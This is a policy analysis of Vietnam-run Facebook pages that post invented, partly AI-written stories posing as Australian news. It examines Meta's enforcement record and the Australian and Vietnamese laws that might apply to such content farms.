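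Meta could also end fact-checking in Australia, as it did in the United States. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta is testing notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for fact-checkers. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, urged it to keep both. If Meta ended fact-checking in Australia on the same terms as in the United States, AAP FactCheck could still publish its articles, but Meta would no longer reduce a post's audience because of them.

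### Enforcement against inauthentic behaviour

Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* policy is the route most likely to end in removal, and it applies whether or not a page's stories are false. It forbids using networks of deceptive accounts and pages under common control to mislead people about the identity or origin of whoever they represent, or to get around Meta's other rules. A page run by people in Vietnam who pose as an Australian newspaper appears to fit, but Meta still has to establish that the page belongs to such a network.

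The policy used to be more specific. The change log in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, the American edition of the policy, shows earlier bans on misleading people about a page's purpose, popularity or ownership. It also shows a ban on foreigners using deceptive pages "to falsely represent a domestic or local voice", which describes many of the pages about Australian politics almost exactly. Meta has dropped these bans from the current text, and the log doesn't give a date or a reason. Meta may still treat such cases as deception about identity or origin, but a complaint should rely on the current wording.

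Meta also defines foreign interference differently from Australian law. Its definition covers sophisticated inauthentic behaviour by people outside the country they are targeting, where false identities are central and the methods are meant to avoid detection or appear authentic. No government has to be involved, so when Meta says it removed a page for foreign interference, this doesn't mean it found a foreign government behind the page. An earlier version applied only to operations that mainly sought to manipulate public debate, but Meta has dropped that condition, so a business could now qualify.

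Meta has published the results of at least one such investigation concerning Australia, in its quarterly threat report. *China-based network pushed for Aust Sikh protests* (McManagan, 2024) reports that Meta removed 37 Facebook accounts, 13 pages, five groups and nine Instagram accounts that promoted a fake protest movement. For the Vietnam-run pages, journalists have so far had to rely mainly on short statements from the company.

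### What happened to the pages journalists reported

The table shows what is publicly known about the main cases.

| Pages | Raised by | What happened to them | What appeared later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball fan pages | AFP, October 2025 | Meta removed some | Similar pages about other sports |
| Swim Hub and Swim Aquatics | AAP FactCheck, October to December 2025 | Both disappeared | Aussie Swim Hub and AU Swim Aquatics, created in April 2026 |
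| 20 mixed fake-news pages | ABC News Verify, March 2026 | Meta removed most | More fake political pages |
| Sports and human-interest pages | AFP, March 2026 | Meta removed 13 | Other pages with the same kind of story |
| The Australian, Australia Times and The Australian Bulletin | AAP FactCheck, March 2026 | No reported removal | Pages with two of the names, still posting in August and October |
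| The Viral Brief | AAP FactCheck, June 2026 | No reported removal | A page of the same name, posting in September |

AFP gave Meta a list of 32 baseball pages, with names such as "Dodgers Dynasty" and "Yankee Nation". The Japan Times (2025) published AFP's investigation on 20 October, shortly before the World Series. *Phony AI content stealing fan attention during baseball playoffs*, eNCA's version of the report, puts the pages' combined following at 248,000. One page claimed that the Los Angeles Dodgers star Shohei Ohtani had built a $5 million dog sanctuary. Another story, about a player who left a struggling waitress a huge tip, was told about three different players.

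AFP called the US phone numbers listed on the baseball pages and reached a motel and a doctor's office with no connection to the pages. Meta said it was investigating the pages and their administrators. Chen and colleagues later reported that the investigation had prompted removals but did not say how many, so the share of the 32 pages that Meta removed is not known outside the company.

In March 2026 Meta removed most of the 20 pages in the ABC's investigation for inauthentic behaviour. ABC News Verify doesn't give the exact number, and it had found more fake political accounts by the time it published. Meta also removed 13 pages that month after AFP asked about the network it had investigated. AU News Today, which carried similar stories, had started in mid-February, before these removals. If the same people ran it, they already had another page running when Meta removed the others.

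The swimming pages are the best documented case of pages coming back. The New Daily (2025) described Swim Hub and Swim Aquatics as active on 8 December, and Swim Aquatics was still posting after the Bondi attack on 14 December. Both had gone by July. Elmas (2026), in *Comm Games swim team targeted with disinformation*, calls Swim Hub "deleted" and says Swim Aquatics "eventually disappeared". It isn't clear whether the administrators took the pages down or Meta did so after Swimming Australia asked for posts to be removed.

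AU Swim Aquatics appeared on 2 April 2026, at most 109 days after the last known activity of the old page with a similar name. Aussie Swim Hub also appeared that month. Both pages have administrators in Vietnam, and their posts lead to websites full of ads, as the old pages' posts did. AU Swim Aquatics falsely announced that Kyle Chalmers had withdrawn from the Commonwealth Games over a "family scandal". Aussie Swim Hub portrayed the retired champion Ian Thorpe as defending a 13-year-old swimmer from the media.

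The similar names and timing suggest that the same people returned, but someone else could have copied a formula that worked. Meta can compare the administrators' accounts to help tell which happened. Facebook's *Making Pages More Transparent and Accountable* (2019) announced that when the company removed a page, it might also remove others with the same administrators or a similar name, even if they hadn't yet broken enough rules to be removed on their own. Meta's *Account Integrity* policy now covers pages that someone creates or repurposes to get around a removal. If Meta did remove the old swimming pages, it had good reason to check the new ones.

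### Whether Australia Times is the same page

On 6 October 2026 Elmas listed a page called Australia Times among the active ones. On 31 March AAP FactCheck, part of a national news agency, had published evidence that a page of that name was fake. If they are the same page, it stayed up for at least six months after that report. Neither article gives a numerical identifier, which would show whether they are the same.

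In August, Elmas found a page called The Australian Bulletin, with administrators in Vietnam, publishing a false message of condolence for the tennis champion Rod Laver. Two of the three March names were therefore still in use, or in use again, months later. It is more likely that the March pages had stayed up, because no report mentions Meta removing any of them, and it would be a little odd to give replacement pages names that fact-checkers already knew.

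Australia Times is probably the same page, but an article shouldn't state this as fact. A creation date after March in the October page's transparency record would rule out that possibility, while former names about Emmerdale would make it almost certain. The saved copy of the October post may also contain the page's identifier, which an investigator could compare with any saved copy from March.

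### Whether Meta could find the pages itself

Senator Fatima Payman thinks Meta could do more if it wanted to. She told the ABC that if Meta can detect copyrighted music in seconds, it can "certainly detect coordinated AI-generated smear pages". Meta said it was constantly enforcing its policy on inauthentic behaviour through manual work and automated systems.

Payman's comparison with song recognition works for copied posts. Software recognises a song by comparing it with a recording, and Meta already finds near-identical copies of rated posts in a similar way. This method can't identify a newly invented quarrel in the Senate, because there is no original to match. But Meta can find the network without judging the story, because it can see which accounts manage several pages, which pages publish the same text at the same moment and which websites they all link to.

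Meta already has milder measures for some of these signs. Under its rules on "inauthentic sharing", it reduces the spread of posts when many seemingly separate pages publish the same content at high rates. It has also said it may temporarily limit posts that get an unexpectedly large audience, especially outside the poster's country. A Vietnam-run page that suddenly becomes popular in Queensland fits that description well. Meta hasn't said publicly whether it applied either measure to the Australian pages.

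Meta's response to journalists' lists is the best evidence for Payman's position. Meta removed most of the 20 pages the ABC listed, and 81 of the 95 American hoax pages that Silverman found. Its existing rules were enough to remove these pages once somebody pointed them out. Journalists report the most obvious cases, so the share of all suspicious pages that break the rules may be lower. But Meta should find the obvious cases first.

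In August 2025 Silverman described more than 100 foreign-run hoax pages as thriving under Meta's relaxed moderation. One page got over 200,000 reactions, comments and shares for a false story about a new show with the American television hosts Stephen Colbert and Rachel Maddow. Another post reached more than 36 million views in four days. These figures show that hoaxes spread widely after Meta loosened its rules, but they don't include a comparison with the period before. Vietnam-linked content farms were already active years earlier. Meta's change in the United States explains even less in Australia, where fact-checking continued.

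In fairness to Meta, it moderates at a very large scale. It took action against a billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta moves to curb AI-driven 'unoriginal' content on Facebook*. More aggressive software would also remove more honest pages. Nearly 30,000 users signed a petition that complained of wrongful suspensions and asked for better human oversight, according to the same article. Slashdot reports users' complaints that Meta rejected almost all requests for review, and Meta's reply that wrongful suspensions had not increased. Neither the petition nor Meta's reply includes an error rate.

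Even a low error rate can flag many honest pages, as it does with AI text detectors. Suppose Meta's software screens a million pages, 1,000 of which belong to deceptive networks. If it catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags one honest page in 1,000, it will flag 900 deceptive pages and 999 honest ones. Removing them all automatically would be unacceptable, but checking 1,899 pages by hand is a modest job for a company with more than 15,000 reviewers. The risk of mistakes is therefore a reason for human review, but it doesn't explain waiting until a journalist contacts the company.

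### Alternatives to removal

Stopping payments is less drastic than removal, but Meta has often reversed it. *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026), discussed earlier, examined 290 often-debunked pages and was produced by the non-profit What To Fix, working with a Bosnian fact-checking organisation. Only 51 of the pages had ever joined one of Meta's payment schemes. Of those that lost their payments, 84 per cent later got them back, and Meta lifted more than half of the restrictions within a month.

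Those short restrictions are surprising because Meta's penalty for repeated false posts is supposed to last 90 days. Some pages may have corrected their posts or appealed successfully, but several got their payments back while the fact-checker's ratings still stood. Meta didn't answer the researchers' questions, and the sample comes from one fact-checker in one region, so Meta's record in Australia may differ. The researchers want suspensions to get longer with each offence and to cover any other accounts belonging to the person being paid. Quick appeals are important because a wrong decision would cost an honest publisher income.

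Showing administrators' countries beside each post would save readers from having to look for them in the transparency record. A swimming fan in Perth might be warier of a page with "Vietnam" under its name, but the label wouldn't always be clear. Atkinson (2026), in *Messi, Socceroos targeted with World Cup disinformation*, describes a page called Aussie Match Day with administrators in Vietnam, Canada, Afghanistan, Bangladesh and the Central African Republic. Other pages disclose no usable location. In the Canadian election study by Lavigne and colleagues, the United States was among the countries that advertisers most often reported, along with Ukraine and Vietnam.

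Country labels could also hurt honest pages. A Vietnamese-Australian community group may have relatives in Vietnam helping to run its page, and a small business in Brisbane may pay someone in Manila to answer messages. Readers might wrongly think either page is fake. Meta could reduce this risk by labelling a page only when it presents itself as local news or a local fan club and has no administrator in the country it claims to be from. It could test the label on a random half of users and measure whether they click and share less. The EU figure for fact-check warnings suggests that some users would, but a country name is a much weaker warning than a notice that a story is false.

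Limits on renaming would have made it harder to turn an Emmerdale fan page into The Australian and keep its followers. They would not have affected AU Swim Aquatics or Down Under Daily, which were new pages. A ban on renaming would go too far, because clubs change sponsors, charities merge and businesses rebrand. Meta could instead tell followers when a page changes both its name and its subject, and ask whether they want to keep following it. Legitimate pages would lose some inactive followers, but a page that switched from a soap opera to the Australian Senate would probably lose many more.

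Clubs and leagues can warn their fans without Meta's permission. A club could list its official accounts, explain how it announces serious news about players and pin a warning when a fake death notice appears. Orchinik and Rand found that a warning beforehand made AI less persuasive, which suggests that this could help, although they tested political messages and not football news. Such warnings do little harm to honest pages, but a vague one about "fan pages" could drive people away from real ones. The club can avoid that by naming particular fakes after checking them.

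A warning on an official page may also miss the people who most need it, because they may follow only unofficial pages. Some baseball fans tried to reach these people by leaving reviews on the fake pages saying the content was false. Clubs could also try to reach them by asking supporters' groups to share the clubs' warnings.

### How to tell whether a removal worked

The success of removals is better measured by how long an operator takes to regain its audience than by the number of pages removed, because an operator may lose ten pages with few readers and keep the one with most of the audience. Before a removal, an investigator would record the page's average weekly reactions, comments and shares over four weeks. Afterwards, they would look for replacements that link to the same websites or use the same advertising identifiers, and count the weeks until those pages together reach half the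 removed page's average.

Investigators should save these figures before they write to Meta. They should also ask which rule the page broke and whether Meta removed the administrators' accounts and other linked pages. If the accounts remain, the same people can start again more easily.

AU Swim Aquatics had existed for 96 days when AAP FactCheck wrote about it, but the audience sizes of this page and the older Swim Aquatics aren't known. If the new page already had as many readers as the old one, the old page's disappearance reduced readership for only a few months. If it had a tenth as many, the disappearance was fairly effective, even though a similar page appeared.

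Suppose a replacement page starts with no readers and takes four months to rebuild the old audience at a steady rate, with its income rising in step to the earlier estimate of $1,650 a month for a busy page. It would earn about $206 if Meta removed it after one month, and about $16,500, or 80 times as much, if Meta left it up for a year. The sums are rough, but removing each new page early would hurt the business far more than removing a large batch once a year.

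The success of removals also depends on how they affect genuine pages. Meta could publish how many pages it removed for inauthentic behaviour each quarter, how many it restored on appeal and how long those owners waited. Without those figures, outsiders can see when a fake page returns, but not how many real fan clubs' pages Meta removed along with the fake ones.

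## Which laws apply in Australia and Vietnam

In September 2026, the Vietnam-run page Mood Space posted a story that Andrew Hastie had evidence that could put Anthony Albanese in prison for 30 years. Suppose a private company in Hanoi runs the page, no government pays it, and a language model wrote the linked article. The company hasn't committed the foreign interference offence, which requires a foreign principal. The table shows what could be done about the story under other laws and rules.

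| Law or code | Who could act | Against whom | Heaviest penalty | Does it cover the story? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal authorisation rules | Electoral Commissioner | Whoever approved the content | 120 penalty units, roughly $40,000 for a person | No |
| Federal ban on misleading voters about casting a vote | Federal prosecutors | The publisher | Three years in prison | No |
| Truth-in-advertising laws in South Australia and the ACT | Their electoral commissions | The advertiser | A fine | No |
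| Defamation | Albanese | The publisher, and Meta if it ignores a complaint | Damages | Yes |
| Industry code on disinformation | Anyone, by complaint | Meta | None | Perhaps |
| Digital duty of care | The eSafety Commissioner | Meta | $109.2 million in the bill as introduced | Doubtful |
| Vietnam's AI law | Vietnamese authorities | The company | Left to government decrees | Yes |
| Vietnam's Decree 330 | Vietnamese authorities | The company | 60 million dong (about US$2,300), plus its profits | Probably |

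### Why federal electoral law misses the story

The rule that political advertisements must name whoever authorised them applies only to electoral matter, which the Australian Electoral Commission's *Fact sheet* (2026) defines as information communicated for the dominant purpose of influencing how people vote. The commission's *Electoral matter and electoral expenditure fact sheet* adds that a communication can have only one dominant purpose. A company that invents stories for advertising money can therefore argue that its posts aren't electoral matter, and the evidence that the pages are a business supports that argument.

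Electoral matter needs an authorisation line only in some cases. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Commonwealth Electoral Act 1918* (2026), the official text as of 31 March, requires one on paid advertisements, printed items such as leaflets and posters, and anything communicated by or for a party, candidate, member of parliament or other body with disclosure duties. An ordinary Facebook post by a company in Hanoi is none of these. The false line naming the Australian Christian Lobby was deceptive, but incorrect details break this rule only when an authorisation line is required.

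The company would come closer to breaking the law if it paid Facebook to promote the post. A 2022 amendment published on the Federal Register of Legislation banned "foreign campaigners", which include foreign companies, from authorising paid electoral advertisements. It aimed to let only people with a legitimate connection to Australia influence its elections. But the Act exempts foreigners who act wholly in a foreign country, unless that country has a corresponding law. A company that operates only from Hanoi could claim this exemption, which undermines the ban in a case where Australians might expect it to apply. The commission could argue that placing an advertisement with Facebook for Australian users is partly conduct in Australia, and a court would have to decide.

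The commission has pursued much smaller cases when it had a named Australian person or organisation to sue. The Federal Court of Australia dealt with Facebook posts that Andrew Laming, a member of parliament, made during the 2019 election campaign. Fourteen people had seen one of the posts. The dispute over whether to count breaches by post or by viewer reached the High Court in *Laming v Electoral Commissioner of the Australian Electoral Commission* (2025). The commissioner also sued a Mr Davis in the Federal Court over 47,784 pamphlets in the Sydney electorate of Wentworth. The Australian Electoral Commission's *AEC Statement* (2026) concerns a court decision on unauthorised signs of the construction union CFMEU.

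The Act also bans material likely to mislead voters, but only "in relation to the casting of a vote". The High Court held in 1981 that this phrase refers to the act of voting, not the reasons for choosing a candidate. The ban applies only from the issue of the election writs until the polls close. It doesn't cover a false claim that Albanese committed crimes, even on election day. Posting the wrong voting date in the last week of a campaign is an offence. Parliament extended that offence to some conduct abroad, so being in Vietnam wouldn't necessarily protect the pages' administrators.

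### Truth in political advertising

South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) go further and ban misleading statements of fact in electoral advertisements. South Australia has had its law for 40 years, and the ACT adopted its own about five years ago with the support of all three main parties, according to Browne (2025), who campaigns for such laws at the Australia Institute, a think tank. Members of the public can complain, and the electoral commissions can ask an advertiser to withdraw or correct a claim.

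Neither law helps Albanese, because the laws cover state and territory elections and the Mood Space story is about a federal politician. South Australia's law would be more likely to apply to a false story about the state's premier, but the commission would still have to show that a Facebook post is an advertisement and find someone to correct it.

The other jurisdictions in the news have no truth in political advertising law. The New Daily's *Voters want truth in political advertising. Will our politicians listen?* (2026), an opinion piece by Browne, reports that more than 31,500 people in New South Wales signed a petition for one before the state votes in March 2027. The Point's *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political ads* (2026) reports that Parliament debated the petition, but neither the Labor government nor the Coalition opposition promised to act.

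Federal Labor agrees in principle that such a law would be good for elections, but it shelved its own proposal so it could work on donations and spending, according to AAP's *Political truth laws get tick, AI threat to poll pruned*. Independents have continued to introduce bills. The Parliament of Australia's *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2025 (No. 2)* (2025) would cover materially misleading electoral matter, including deepfakes, and require a statement on anything made or modified with AI. The Daily Aus' *The push to make it illegal to lie in political ads* (2026) describes a separate bill by the independent MP Zali Steggall, her fifth in five years, for a standards board that could order corrections and issue fines of up to $300,000. A parliamentary committee on the 2025 election deferred generative AI to a final report due in November 2026, according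 to The Southern Wire's *An assault on democracy according to inquiry* (2026).

These proposals mainly target Australian campaigners who pay for misleading advertisements. The pages rarely need to advertise, because Facebook recommends their posts for free. A board in Canberra would also have as much trouble collecting $300,000 from page operators in Hanoi as the electoral commission would have collecting $40,000.

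### Defamation

Albanese has a good defamation case in principle, because the story names him, suggests that he committed a serious crime, and is false. The company's location in Vietnam matters little, because the High Court held in 2002, in a case against the American publisher Dow Jones, that an online article counts as published wherever someone reads it.

In most of the country, he would also have to prove that the story caused or was likely to cause serious harm to his reputation. Page views would help him prove this, but most people who saw the post may have already thought badly of him, and the linked article described the claim as fabricated. He would normally have a year from publication, until September 2027, to sue.

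Albanese would have to find the company before he could sue it. An Australian court can order Meta to hand over its information about a page's administrators, which may be only a fake name, an email address and the location of a login. If the company ignored the case, Albanese could win by default. However, the Australian judgment would not automatically be enforceable in Vietnam, and the company could close its website and open another.

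Meta is the more practical target. Since 2024, reforms in New South Wales, Victoria and the ACT have given platforms a defence against claims over their users' posts. A platform that receives a proper written complaint keeps this defence only if it takes reasonable steps to block access to the post within seven days. Albanese's lawyers could therefore send Meta the post's address and an explanation of what is false, without knowing who wrote it. This is the strongest legal tool Australian politicians have against these pages. It also carries a risk for free speech, because a cautious platform may block an accurate story about a politician who threatens to sue.

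Defamation law helps with only some of the stories. Hanson would struggle to sue over the invented gift of almost $500,000 because it makes her look generous. A false report that a footballer has died doesn't normally damage his reputation, and in most of Australia the family of someone who has died can't sue on that person's behalf. Each complaint also deals with only one post or a few, but 13 pages published the story about Albanese insulting Credlin.

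### What platforms have to do

The industry group DIGI, whose members include Meta, launched a voluntary code on disinformation and misinformation in 2021 and revised it in December 2022. Signatories promise to reduce harm from such material and to report on their efforts every year. The code covers false content that people spread through inauthentic behaviour, so the Mood Space page could fall under it. Anyone can complain that a company has broken its promises, but DIGI can't issue fines, and a company can leave the code if it dislikes the outcome.

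The federal government tried to replace this arrangement with a binding one. It introduced the Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill in September 2024 and abandoned it in November, when it was clear that the Senate would reject it. The bill would have required large platforms to:

- assess the risk of misinformation and disinformation on their services and publish the results
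- publish their policies on such material and a plan to help users judge what they read
- keep records and give information to the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the media regulator.

ACMA could also have approved industry codes and, if those failed, imposed its own standards. A company that broke a standard would have risked a fine of up to 5 per cent of its global turnover. For Meta, the maximum would have been about US$8 billion, based on its 2024 revenue of about US$164 billion.

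The bill covered content that was reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive and reasonably likely to cause serious harm, for example to an election, public health or a religious group. It exempted satire and professional news. Codes and standards could require a platform to remove content or ban users only for disinformation involving inauthentic behaviour.

Critics, including the Coalition, objected that many political disputes are about claims that are hard to verify, and that official views on public health sometimes turn out to be wrong. They also thought it unfair that a newspaper columnist would be exempt but a reader repeating the column's claims would not. The most serious objection was that a platform could be fined billions for leaving up too much but nothing for taking down too much, so it might remove true but controversial posts to be safe. The limit on compulsory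 removal only partly answers this, because a platform could still remove such posts voluntarily to make its risk assessment look better.

Supporters replied that Meta already decides what Australians see and explains few of those decisions. The bill was largely about disclosure, which is also where it would have helped most with the Vietnam-run pages. ACMA could have asked Meta how many pages it had found, how many Australians saw them and how long they stayed up, all of which journalists have had to guess.

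The bill would probably have covered the network more easily than any individual story. It would have imposed duties on Meta regardless of where the publisher was, and a group of pages posing as Australian newspapers fairly clearly counts as inauthentic behaviour. But a single false story about Albanese, two years before a federal election, might not have met the serious harm test. Posts that depicted Hanson threatening Muslims with the loss of their citizenship after the Bondi attack would have been a stronger case, because the harms covered by the bill included vilification of religious groups.

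Parliament has since passed a different law for platforms. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reported its passage on 25 November. The law covers social media, games, apps and AI chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms* (2026). Platforms must protect users from "seriously harmful material and conduct", as quoted in The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026). The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) also lists provisions on risk assessments, complaints, children and "excluded material".

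An invented quarrel between politicians does not clearly count as seriously harmful material. A complaint to the eSafety Commissioner, who enforces online safety law, would have a better chance if it concerned posts that had led to threats against a player or a religious group. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that Australians gain new powers to pursue damages. A lawyer advising a target of the pages should look at those powers, but an embarrassed politician may well not qualify.

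### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 and was the first in South-East Asia, according to Chen and colleagues. Giano Libot, an open-source intelligence analyst, told them that the region still has little policy on this kind of misinformation. Vietnam's law nevertheless fits the Mood Space story much better than anything in Australia's electoral law.

VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an English translation from the government's news portal, distinguishes companies that supply AI systems, called providers, from people who use them commercially, called deployers. A content farm that has a language model write its articles is a deployer. The definition excludes people who use AI only for personal, non-commercial purposes, but this exception wouldn't cover someone who earns advertising money from the output.

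Deployers must clearly notify the public when text, sound, pictures or video made or edited with AI could confuse people about whether events or people are real. The article about Albanese's supposed prison term needs such a notice. Pictures, sound and video that imitate real people or recreate real events also need a recognisable label. The fake courtroom pictures of Helen Haines would have needed one if a company in Vietnam had made them. Providers must add a machine-readable mark, such as the watermarks Driver found in those pictures, but this mark doesn't replace the label.

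The government set out the detailed rules in Decree 142, in force since 1 May. According to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Mandatory labels required for AI-generated content* (2026), the decree also requires disclosure when AI content may confuse people about its origin. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that it applies to both foreign and Vietnamese entities.

The law appears to cover a Vietnamese company that publishes only for foreigners. It applies to Vietnamese organisations and individuals, and to foreign ones that take part in AI activities in Vietnam. It contains no exception for readers abroad, and the duty to notify "the public" isn't limited to the Vietnamese public. But officials could read the law more narrowly. For example, the ban on falsified content that endangers national security or public order probably refers to Vietnam's security and order.

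The law also bans using fake people or events to deceive intentionally and systematically, if this seriously harms someone's legitimate rights. This ban fits a network of invented news better than the labelling rules do, although investigators would have to prove the harm. Victims can claim compensation under Vietnam's civil law. The definition of an affected person includes anyone whose reputation suffers and does not mention nationality, so in theory Albanese could sue in Hanoi.

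Two provisions weaken the law in practice, at least for now. The law allows administrative penalties and criminal prosecution, but leaves the details of administrative penalties to the government. It also gives AI systems already operating on 1 March 2026 another 12 months to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. A content farm might claim that it has until 1 March 2027, though the claim would be weaker if it has since switched to a newer model. The authorities can also suspend a system before the deadline if it risks serious harm.

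Unlike Australian journalists, Vietnamese inspectors can demand system logs and technical records from a company. They could use these records, rather than an AI text detector, to show that AI wrote an article.

### Vietnam's rules on false information

A case against the Mood Space operator could also rest on the story being false, whether or not AI wrote it. The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026), dated 19 August, punishes people who create or spread untruthful information that affects the lawful rights and interests of others. Setting up or managing a website or social media page for this purpose carries a fine of 20 to 30 million dong, and organisations pay double. The decree sets the same fine for websites and accounts that cause confusion about which organisation is providing the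 information, a provision that fits the imitation news outlets.

The highest fine for a company under either provision is 60 million dong, or about US$2,300. That is about six weeks' income for a busy page, on the earlier rough estimate of $1,650 a month, so an operator could treat it as a business expense. But if a company's page carries false information, the authorities can also suspend the company for one to three months, take away its domain name and make it surrender its illicit profits. Surrendering a year's profits from one busy page could cost the company more than eight times the fine.

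A separate decree has raised the top fine for individuals who spread serious false news from 20 million to 50 million dong, according to VietNamNet's *Will sharing news links on Facebook lead to fines in Vietnam?* (2026). When two decrees cover the same act, officials have to work out which one applies.

Vietnam's rules on false information also protect the state from criticism by its own citizens. Decree 330 sets fines of 10 to 20 million dong for untruthful or distorted content that affects the reputation of state bodies. It also punishes "inappropriate" content about leaders and unverified information about the country's revolutionary traditions. These terms are vague enough for officials to apply them to critics as easily as to content farms.

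Vietnam was policing online rumours long before the current decree. Nguyen (2022), in *How Vietnam Utilizes “Fake News” Accusations To Justify Digital Repression*, describes an online commentator in Hanoi whom the authorities fined 7.5 million dong, then about US$320. Police accused him of spreading a rumour that the chairman of Vingroup, Vietnam's largest conglomerate, could not leave the country. Vietnamese investigators can evidently trace the person behind a social media post when the subject matters to them.

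Australian officials who ask Vietnam to act should therefore rely on its labelling and impersonation rules, not its ban on false information. Those rules fit the pages well, and Vietnam could enforce them without deciding which political claims are true. A request based on the ban would support a system that also punishes domestic critics.

### Who could enforce the rules

Vietnam's response so far includes teaching people to recognise false information. On 31 July, the Ministry of Public Security's cybercrime department launched a national campaign with the slogan "Verify Before You Trust" (*Việt Nam launches TinAI? campaign to strengthen information verification skills*, Việt Nam News, 2026). The department's director, Lieutenant General Lê Xuân Minh, said that no agency can keep up with the millions of pieces of content that appear every day. The campaign may help Vietnamese readers, but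 it does not help Australians who see invented stories from Hanoi.

Chen and colleagues' report mentions the new AI law but no Vietnamese action against the people who run the pages. These operators may have less reason to fear the authorities than a commentator who writes about Vingroup, since they offend only foreign politicians and bring foreign money into the country.

Australia's Electoral Commissioner can demand information from people "within or outside Australia", but only to check compliance with the authorisation rules, which don't cover most of the posts. A company in Hanoi could also ignore such a demand. Meta would find that harder because it has staff and income in Australia, so it is the only party to the Mood Space story that an Australian regulator can easily reach. The government withdrew the bill that would have let ACMA question Meta about such pages.

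Shaanan Cohney, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Melbourne, told Chen and colleagues that networks like these are getting harder to bring down. BeeUp would be an easy place for Vietnamese authorities to start, because its chief executive has admitted on camera that his staff publish fake news, and they wouldn't have to trace an anonymous page to find the company. A complaint could go to Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, which leads on the AI law, with saved copies of unlabelled articles and evidence of who published them. It would have to arrive fairly soon to lead to penalties under Decree 330, because the authorities have only a year from the end of a violation to impose them.
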